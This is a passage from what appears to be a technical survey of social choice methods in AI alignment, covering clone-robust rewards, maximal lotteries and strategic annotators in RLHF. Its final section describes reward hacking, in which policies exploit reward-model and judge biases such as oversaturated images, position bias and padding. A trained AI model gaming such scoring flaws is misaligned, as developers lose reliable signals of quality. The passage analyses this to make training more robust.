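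Real rankings are kinder than these examples. Delemazure analysed 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas Machine. A language model wrote all four statements in a set from the same five people's opinions, so they are fairly close to a group of rollouts. In 36.5% of the sets, at least two statements were perfect clones, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. The table shows how often removing one of a pair left the result intact:

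| Rule | Perfect clones | Clones for four of the five people |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% |

Rules that pass the exact test were also more stable with near-clones, although the theorem rules out a guarantee.

### A reward model that discounts duplicates

Duplicates also affect the scalar reward model, because an idealised Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt Tideman's condition to this setting. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing reward by more than δ.

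This condition requires every reward to stay the same when a response is duplicated, whereas Tideman's requires only that the winner stay the same. It applies when the recorded win rates match the true ones. With few comparisons, a copy can supply useful extra data, so the rewards need not stay the same.

The standard fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, fails even for an exact copy. The proof uses a population of three types, making up 40%, 30% and 30%, whose average preferences form a cycle. A beats B with probability 0.64, B beats C with 0.64, and C beats A with 0.55. The table gives each response's total wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win:

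| Responses in the data | A | B | each C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| A, B and two copies of C | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 |

The highest reward moves from A to B. No choice of ε can prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from the original. Merging responses with identical embeddings would fix this case, but not one where a paraphrase replaces the exact copy.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each response y a weight w(y) and minimizing

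−Σ w(y) × w(z) × P(y beats z) × ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(y) × r(y)²

where the first sum runs over pairs of responses and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rewards then follow the order of the weighted average win rates, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight.

Each response is treated as a point in a space of possible responses, and its weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, if the space is a square with sides of length 1 and there are responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), the copy's weight is 0.395 and the third response's weight drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the third response had alone, and the other two weights fall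 slightly to 0.34 and 0.24.

The method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes only gradually with the response's position. A close copy then has almost the same win rates as the original and takes most of its weight from the original, so the quantity being minimized hardly changes. The proof bounds the change in any reward by a constant times √ε.

In the three-response example with three copies of C, if A and B each have a weight of 1/3 and each copy of C has a weight of 1/9, the weighted average win rates are 0.57 for A and 0.47 for B and C, the same as without the extra copies.

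The experiment used descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators. Of the annotators, 40% were told to prefer romance to art and art to food, 30% to prefer food to romance and romance to art, and 30% to prefer art to food and food to romance. If the simulated annotators follow these instructions, romance beats art by 70 to 30, art beats food by 70 to 30, and food beats romance by 60 to 40. This is the three-response example with slightly different numbers. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

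Averaged over 20 training runs, the standard fit gave romance the highest reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, as the calculation with copies of C would predict. The weighted fit gave romance the highest reward on both datasets, and its rewards hardly differed between them.

The experiment confirms that the effect predicted by theory also occurs in neural networks, which generalise between responses, when each response appears in only one comparison. It provides little evidence of how often duplicates distort real reward models, because the researchers chose preferences and topics that would produce the problem. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might be more balanced.

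### Deciding what counts as a duplicate

The weights depend on how responses are represented as points, the distance measure, and the space of possible responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to these choices. In the Paris experiment, the points were embeddings with up to 1,500 dimensions. The researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from a cube in that space and finding the nearest description to each. Many points in the cube correspond to no sensible answer, so a response can gain weight by being the nearest one to a large region of such points. Romance also stayed first when they used a second, narrower space.

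Embedding distance can be a poor guide to whether two answers are the same. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, up to a third of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, so merging everything above that threshold would combine many distinct answers. The number of distinct answers also depends on the clustering method. Across their twelve topics, one method found between 4 and 23 groups of metaphors per topic, while another found between 20 and 52.

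The opposite mistake, treating different responses as duplicates, may be worse. Two proofs that differ by one minus sign can be almost identical as text, although one is right and the other wrong. This breaks the assumption that rewards change gradually with distance, and weighting would treat the correct proof as a copy of the incorrect one.

Some training methods already measure similarity within a group to reward variety. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes two. DGRPO uses a response's average embedding distance from the others, while DARLING uses a trained classifier to sort the group into sets of equivalent answers. A classifier can learn to ignore wording and detect a wrong sign, so it seems the better basis for weights in mathematics or code. But its decision is all or nothing, so if a small change in wording moves a response from one set to another, all the weights change abruptly.

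### Clone-invariant ratings inside a training group

Leaderboards for language models have the same problem, because developers release many versions of a model and users submit many similar prompts. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, note that anyone could raise a model's position on Chatbot Arena by submitting many prompts of a kind it handles well. Their rating method treats evaluation as a game, for example between two models and a player who chooses the prompt. A joint distribution of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed strategy instead. A strategy's rating is the average gain from committing to it, which is zero or negative in such an equilibrium. The procedure is:

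1. Find the joint distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that limit this minimum.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until all have ratings.

The method solves a linear program in each round. Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change any existing ratings, and the copy gets the same rating as the original. Earlier methods with this property covered only two-player zero-sum games.

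Pairwise comparison within a group is a game of that simpler kind. If the maximal lottery is unique, a rollout's deviation rating is its average margin against the lottery. In the three-response example, A, B and C all break even against the lottery and get 0. If the poor response D from the previous section joins them, it gets −0.48. Using these ratings as rewards would require comparing every pair and solving a few small linear programs per group, which takes little compute compared with the judge calls. But the ratings don't distinguish between responses in the lottery. Subtracting the group mean would also let duplicates affect the advantages again, though only in size. With one D, the other three responses get +0.12 each, and with three copies of D they get +0.24.

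The lottery's probabilities could serve as rewards instead. With three copies of C, suppose each copy gets 1/6, while A gets 1/3 and B gets 1/6. After subtracting the group mean of 1/5, the total advantage is +0.13 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.10 for the three copies of C together. In general, an answer's total advantage is its share of the lottery minus its share of the group. In groups large enough to contain every answer, the expected update is therefore zero when the model's own probabilities match the lottery, and it points towards the lottery otherwise. Training on win rates instead makes the model's probabilities circle the lottery. Lottery rewards work only if the system doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and small groups that miss an answer would shift the final mixture. Paraphrases could still change a group's lottery abruptly, as X′ did.

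Khalaf and colleagues extend maximal lotteries to populations whose composition is uncertain. Their robust lottery is the distribution p that maximizes

the smallest average margin of p over all opponents and all plausible mixtures of user groups

In an example with English-language and Spanish-language users, model 1 is the Condorcet winner if English speakers cast more than half the votes, but it wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. If any mixture of the two groups is plausible, the robust lottery chooses model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3, which guarantees a win rate of at least 40% against any opponent in either group.

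On data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version spread its probability over four models and had a higher lowest win rate across language groups. The robust lottery is also unaffected by adding any number of inferior versions of a model, as long as no version beats the original or does better than it against any other opponent. This guarantee doesn't cover a paraphrase that narrowly beats the original, such as X′.

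To use robust lotteries in training, developers would need separate win probabilities for each user group. They could train a judge for each group or prompt one judge to answer from each group's point of view. Either way, the number of judge calls grows in proportion to the number of groups, and a judge's answers may not match what the group's members want.

### When copies carry information

Merging duplicates makes sense when the number of copies is accidental, but sometimes that number is part of what the developer wants to learn or control. When Gao and colleagues trained a model to match survey responses, the target was the frequency of each answer, so merging copies would have made it impossible to measure how closely the model matched it. In mathematics, an answer that many separate attempts reach is often more likely to be right, so the number of copies can help identify correct answers.

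Copies can also reduce noise. If the judge samples its verdicts, three copies of C provide three separate comparisons with A. Averaging the three results and counting C as one opponent is therefore less noisy than deleting two of the copies.

The strongest objection to merging duplicates is that, in self-play, the number of copies reflects how often the model currently gives each answer. If duplicates are merged in the three-response example, any group containing all three answers gives A an average win rate of 0.60 and the others 0.45, however common A has become. If every copy counts, a group of six As, one B and one C gives win rates of 0.53 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.56 for C. The largest reward then goes to C, which beats the overused A. Merging would remove this correction, and win-rate training would lose its connection to the maximal lottery.

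Discounting copies is therefore easier to justify in a reward model's training data than in win rates within a group. In a fixed dataset, the number of paraphrases mostly reflects which model wrote the responses and how they were filtered, and the distortion stays in the reward model after the policy has changed. In a group, the copies disappear as soon as the policy stops writing them. Discounting copies within a group makes more sense when the aim is to rank answers on their merits, for example to choose one response to show a user.

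## Who can manipulate the result, and under which rules

So far every vote has been honest, and results changed because the group contained different responses. Annotators can also change a result by marking the worse of two responses as better. The policy casts no votes, but it generates all the candidates, and training pushes it towards whatever the scoring favours, including the judge's mistakes. Theorems about strategyproof rules assume a fixed list of candidates, so they apply only to the annotators.

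### A false ranking under Borda's rule

Suppose three annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. This is the earlier example with five annotators under new names. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, Y beats X by 7 points to 6, although three of the five prefer X to everything else. If those three move Y to last place, X wins:

| Reported rankings | X | Y | Z | Winner |
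|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | Y |
| The three report X, Z, Y | 6 | 4 | 5 | X |
| The two also report Z, Y, X | 6 | 2 | 7 | Z |

The last row shows how this can backfire. If the two expect the lie, they can stop X from winning by ranking Z first. Z then wins, although all five annotators prefer Y to Z.

Annotators for a reward model usually label pairs instead of ranking all the responses. The three can then be honest about X in every comparison and lie only when comparing Y with Z. One liar produces a tie between X and Y, and two are enough to make X win. An idealised Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, so the same lie would give X the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with identifying this incentive in 2024. It argues that collecting preference data is therefore a problem of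 mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when participants pursue their own interests.

Under Copeland's rule or a maximal lottery, the three have no reason to lie here, because X beats each rival by 3 to 2 and wins anyway. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the same rankings to argue for maximal lotteries. With other rankings, however, voters can gain by lying under either rule.

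### What the theorems rule out

No rule removes the problem completely. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) summarises the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If a rule doesn't use chance and at least three candidates can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's first choice always wins. With only two candidates, an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof.

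*Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof if a false ranking never raises a voter's expected utility, whatever values the voter attaches to the candidates. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over unilateral rules, in which only one voter affects the outcome, and duple rules, which always choose between the same two candidates. If the rule must also never pick a candidate that everyone likes less than some other, the only option is random dictatorship, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and picks that voter's first choice.

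With equal probabilities, random dictatorship picks X 60% of the time and Y 40%. Another strategyproof rule treats Borda points as lottery tickets, so Y wins with probability 7/15, X with 6/15 and Z with 2/15. If the three move Y to last place, X still has six tickets, and they have only moved tickets from Y to Z, which they like less. The incentive to lie under Borda's rule therefore comes from always choosing the option with the highest score. The drawback of the lottery is that Z wins 13% of the time, although everyone prefers Y to Z.

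According to Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance of being selected among m candidates. For a group of eight responses, that is 25%. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that a lottery with probabilities proportional to Copeland scores reaches the 2/m limit.

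Brandt and Lederer get better results with a weaker standard, under which a lie counts as successful only if it raises the voter's expected utility for every set of values that fits their true ranking. A rule that raises the Copeland scores to a power before turning them into probabilities meets this standard. In a group of eight responses with a consistent majority ranking, a power of 20 gives the Condorcet winner a probability above 95%. Some voters could still gain by lying, depending on how strongly they feel about each response.

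### What maximal lotteries protect against

*Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (Hoang, 2017) proves that under maximal lotteries, no voter has an incentive to misreport their preferences when there is a Condorcet winner. It also proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule with this property within a class of rules based on pairwise comparisons.

Whether an annotator has an incentive to lie depends on how "incentive" is defined. Suppose two annotators rank the responses X, Y, Z, one ranks them Y, X, Z, and two rank them Z, Y, X. Y beats each rival by 3 to 2, so the lottery always picks Y. If one of the two annotators who rank X first instead reports X, Z, Y, then Z beats Y by 3 to 2. The majorities now form a cycle of equal strength, and each response gets a probability of one third. That annotator is now as likely to get something better than Y as something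 worse, so by that measure lying brings no gain.

The liar can gain in expected utility. If the liar values X at 1, Y at 0.2 and Z at 0, the lie raises the expected value from 0.2 to 0.4. If Y's value is exactly halfway between the other two, the lie leaves the expected value unchanged. This is consistent with a result in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025), which shows that for three options whose values are evenly spaced, a rule is strategyproof if it picks the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise picks uniformly at random.

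Two annotators working together can do more than one alone. If both annotators who like X best report X, Z, Y, then Z beats Y by 4 to 1, and the lottery gives X a probability of 60% and Y and Z 20% each. Hoang proves that no rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists can stop every such group. Maximal lotteries resist manipulation by groups when preferences have a one-dimensional structure, for example when people differ only in how long they want an answer to be, provided the false rankings fit that structure too. If Y were the medium-length answer in the example above, a platform that knew this could reject any ranking that put Y last.

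When the majorities form a cycle, even one annotator can gain by misreporting their ranking. Suppose two annotators rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, two rank them C, A, B, and a seventh ranks them A, C, B. The lottery's probabilities are 20% for A, 20% for B and 60% for C. If the seventh reports A, B, C instead, they become 43%, 14% and 43%. The seventh annotator's favourite, A, is now more likely and their least favourite, B, is less likely, so they gain whatever values they attach to the responses. This happens because, in a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Falsely ranking B above C widens B's margin over C, which raises A's probability.

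*Fishburn's Maximal Lotteries* (Brandt, 2023) credits the rule with "a weak variant of strategyproofness". This must be weaker than the standard that Brandt and Lederer use, since the example of the seventh annotator shows that maximal lotteries violate theirs. Brandt and Lederer also prove that, with five or more candidates, no rule can meet their standard if it uses only pairwise margins, treats all candidates alike and never picks a candidate that everyone likes less than another. Maximal lotteries satisfy all three conditions, so any modification that met the standard would have to give up at least one of them.

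### What strategic annotators can do to RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to annotators who want to influence the final policy. In the paper's model, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each can label comparisons as if their weights were different. The developer wants to maximise welfare, the average of the annotators' true rewards.

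One of their examples has two annotators and two responses, which differ on two features we can call detail and warmth. The first response scores 0.5 on both, and the second scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. One annotator values only detail and the other only warmth. If both are honest, the first response wins, with an average reward of 0.5. But the annotator who values detail can pretend to dislike warmth as strongly as they like detail. This false weight on warmth cancels the other annotator's, so the second response wins. The dishonest annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the average falls to 0.375.

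The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator, if the other annotator values both features equally. The liar appears to get nothing from the first response, so the method switches to the second.

An annotator can also lie by claiming to place a high value on a feature that nobody cares about. This can make the annotator's preferred response win if that response has a lot of the feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single annotator can reduce welfare almost to zero this way under a method that maximises estimated average reward.

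With k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives them no incentive to lie, can also provably lose a share (k − 1)/k of the best possible welfare. The loss can be half with two annotators, 80% with five and 99% with 100.

The proof gives each annotator a value of 1 for their favourite response, almost 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest. Each annotator has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice, so picking it gives everyone almost 1. A random dictatorship always picks someone's favourite, which gives one person 1 and the others almost 0, so the average across k annotators is about 1/k. Duple rules don't help when there are many responses, because they rarely include the shared second choice. This is a worst case, and real annotators who agree on a good compromise would often rank it first.

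Limiting the gain from lying is more practical than eliminating it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that limits this gain for groups that care only about the probability of their favourite response. The method isn't strategyproof, but each group does best to name its true favourite and can gain only a bounded amount by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

### A median that resists exaggeration

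Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each annotator's labels.
2. Put a confidence region around each set, to allow for estimation error.
3. Consider every choice of one set of weights from each region, and take the median weight for each feature.
4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

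A median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three annotators give detail weights of 0.2, 0.5 and −3, the mean is −0.77 and the median is 0.2. The third annotator can make the mean negative by exaggerating, but the median stays at 0.2 whatever negative weight they give.

Besides linear rewards, the method assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the median weights matter, and annotators can't gain by lying about the sign of their own weight. The independence assumption is doubtful for language, where more detail usually means less brevity. The developer must also know which annotator gave each label, and the median doesn't protect against one person using several accounts.

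If the method knew the reported weights exactly, it would be strategyproof. With n comparisons per annotator and d features, the gain from lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

constant × κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

where κ is larger when the annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Good coverage of the best policy isn't enough, because a lie could move training towards any other policy.

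If everyone is honest, the stated bound on the loss of welfare is

constant × √(d × ln(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × c × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

where c measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as annotators are added, but the second grows. To keep the second term from growing when the number of annotators doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons.

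The first term depends on the median being close to the mean in a large sample, which holds for symmetric distributions but can fail for skewed ones. If 70% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it a weight of 5, the mean is 0.8 and the median is −1, however many people take part. The method would then minimise a feature that raises average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so the evidence for the method is entirely theoretical.

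### Voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that some simple methods are exactly strategyproof. It also assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features, but in its model each deployment query is a choice between two responses. The system can settle each query by a vote in which extra support for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen. An annotator's utility is the average over queries, so lying about one query can make that answer worse for them but can't improve any answer. Exaggerating has no effect because the vote counts only which response each annotator picks.

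Random dictatorship is a special case in which each response's probability equals its share of the vote. It doesn't require a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model's random choices can give every annotator the same expected utility as random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as desired.

They also prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the training queries match those in deployment. This seems to contradict the Borda example. The difference is in how the system uses the rewards. Suppose the three liars value X at 2, Y at 1 and Z at 0:

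| How the system answers | Value to the three if honest | If they lie about Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the response with the highest reward | 1 | 2 |
| Chooses within each pair with Bradley–Terry probabilities | 1.27 | 1.07 |

In the second row, the lie makes the system choose Z over Y more often, which the three annotators dislike. The fitted probabilities may differ from the vote on individual pairs, but they preserve each response's average win rate, and the annotators' total value depends only on those rates. Group-based reinforcement learning usually moves most of the probability to the response with the highest reward, as in the first row, so annotators again have an incentive to lie.

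The two papers don't conflict on welfare either. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproof methods can reduce welfare, not that none exist. Their proof allows people to rank many responses in any order, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues split deployment into separate choices between two responses. The median method avoids the problem in a similar way, by treating each feature as a separate choice between more and less. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that people report their preferences directly, so their result doesn't cover lies that exploit errors in a reward model fitted to limited data.

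They too find large losses in the worst case. For any random dictatorship, some set of preferences reduces welfare to an arbitrarily small share of the best possible. Suppose 99 people each gain 1 from an answer and the hundredth loses 200. Random dictatorship picks that answer 99% of the time, even though it lowers total welfare. Voting rules that count only which answer each person prefers resist exaggeration because they ignore how strong the preferences are, even when people report them truthfully.

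Wojtowicz and colleagues report that their strategyproof method lost only a limited fraction of welfare on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The language-model response data came from 2,387 annotators. The researchers treat people's choices as honest, so they can measure the method's welfare loss but not how often annotators lie.

### What the policy can exploit

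In an election, a party can enter a decoy to help another of its candidates. Training is unlikely to teach the policy to do this, because each rollout has its own advantage, and a decoy that loses becomes less likely. GRPO even penalises a rollout for raising its groupmates' rewards. The policy instead learns tricks that raise a rollout's own reward, and which tricks work depends on the scoring scheme.

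With scalar rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny bias into a large advantage. Suppose eight images are equally good, but the reward model gives the four darker ones an extra 0.01. Their mean-centred advantages are 0.005, but the division raises them to 1. Wang and colleagues call this "illusory advantage" in their work on Pref-GRPO. They point out that clipping or shrinking the advantages only slows the drift toward images the bias favours, because the policy still gains from producing them.

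Their experiments with the image generator FLUX.1-dev show the damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged how well images matched 600 prompts, and two models not used in training rated image quality:

| Training reward | Match to prompt | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
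| Pref-GRPO (win rates) | 69.46 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPSv2 made images oversaturated and less faithful to the prompt, yet both quality models rated them higher. A developer who relied on those models would have missed the problem. Adding a second reward, CLIP, reduced the oversaturation but didn't eliminate it.

Win rates don't by themselves remove such a bias. If a pairwise judge always chose the darker of two otherwise equal images, the four darker images would again get advantages of 1 after division. If the judge instead sampled its verdicts and chose the darker image 50.25% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a gap of 0.01, their average advantage would be only about 0.01. Tripathi and colleagues found that pairwise judges can also be easier to fool with changes in style.

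A judge's preference for the response it sees first is harder to exploit, because a rollout's text normally doesn't affect its position. The bias mostly adds noise, and if it is constant, judging both orders, as Swap-Pair does, cancels it. A policy can exploit it when position depends on content. For example, if a system lists rollouts in the order they finish, shorter ones tend to come first, so the bias rewards brevity.

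A fixed reference lets the policy specialise in beating that one reference. Suppose the reference is very short, and the judge favours padding only when comparing it with a short answer. A padded answer beats the reference 90% of the time, and a better answer of normal length beats it 70% of the time, but the better answer beats the padded one 80% of the time. Training against the reference rewards padding. If training uses win rates within the group instead, the better answer's win rate is 30 percentage points higher whatever the mix of the two answers, so the policy learns to stop padding.

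Group comparisons don't help if the judge prefers padded responses whatever they are compared with. They can also hide the problem, because the average win rate in a group is always one half. With UnifiedReward, scores rose while the images darkened, so the developers could compare the score curve with the images. With group win rates, they would need a separate comparison, such as having a different judge compare the model with an earlier version.

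None of these experiments directly compares how easily a policy can exploit different rules. Wang and colleagues changed the judge and the rule together. Chang and colleagues kept the same judge but changed how it compared images, and Zhang and colleagues kept the same judge but changed the tournament format. The latter two studies measured the quality of the trained model, which reflects the combined effects of noise, bias and exploitation. A direct test would train the same model with the same judge under several rules and track how far the judge's preferences diverge from people's during training.
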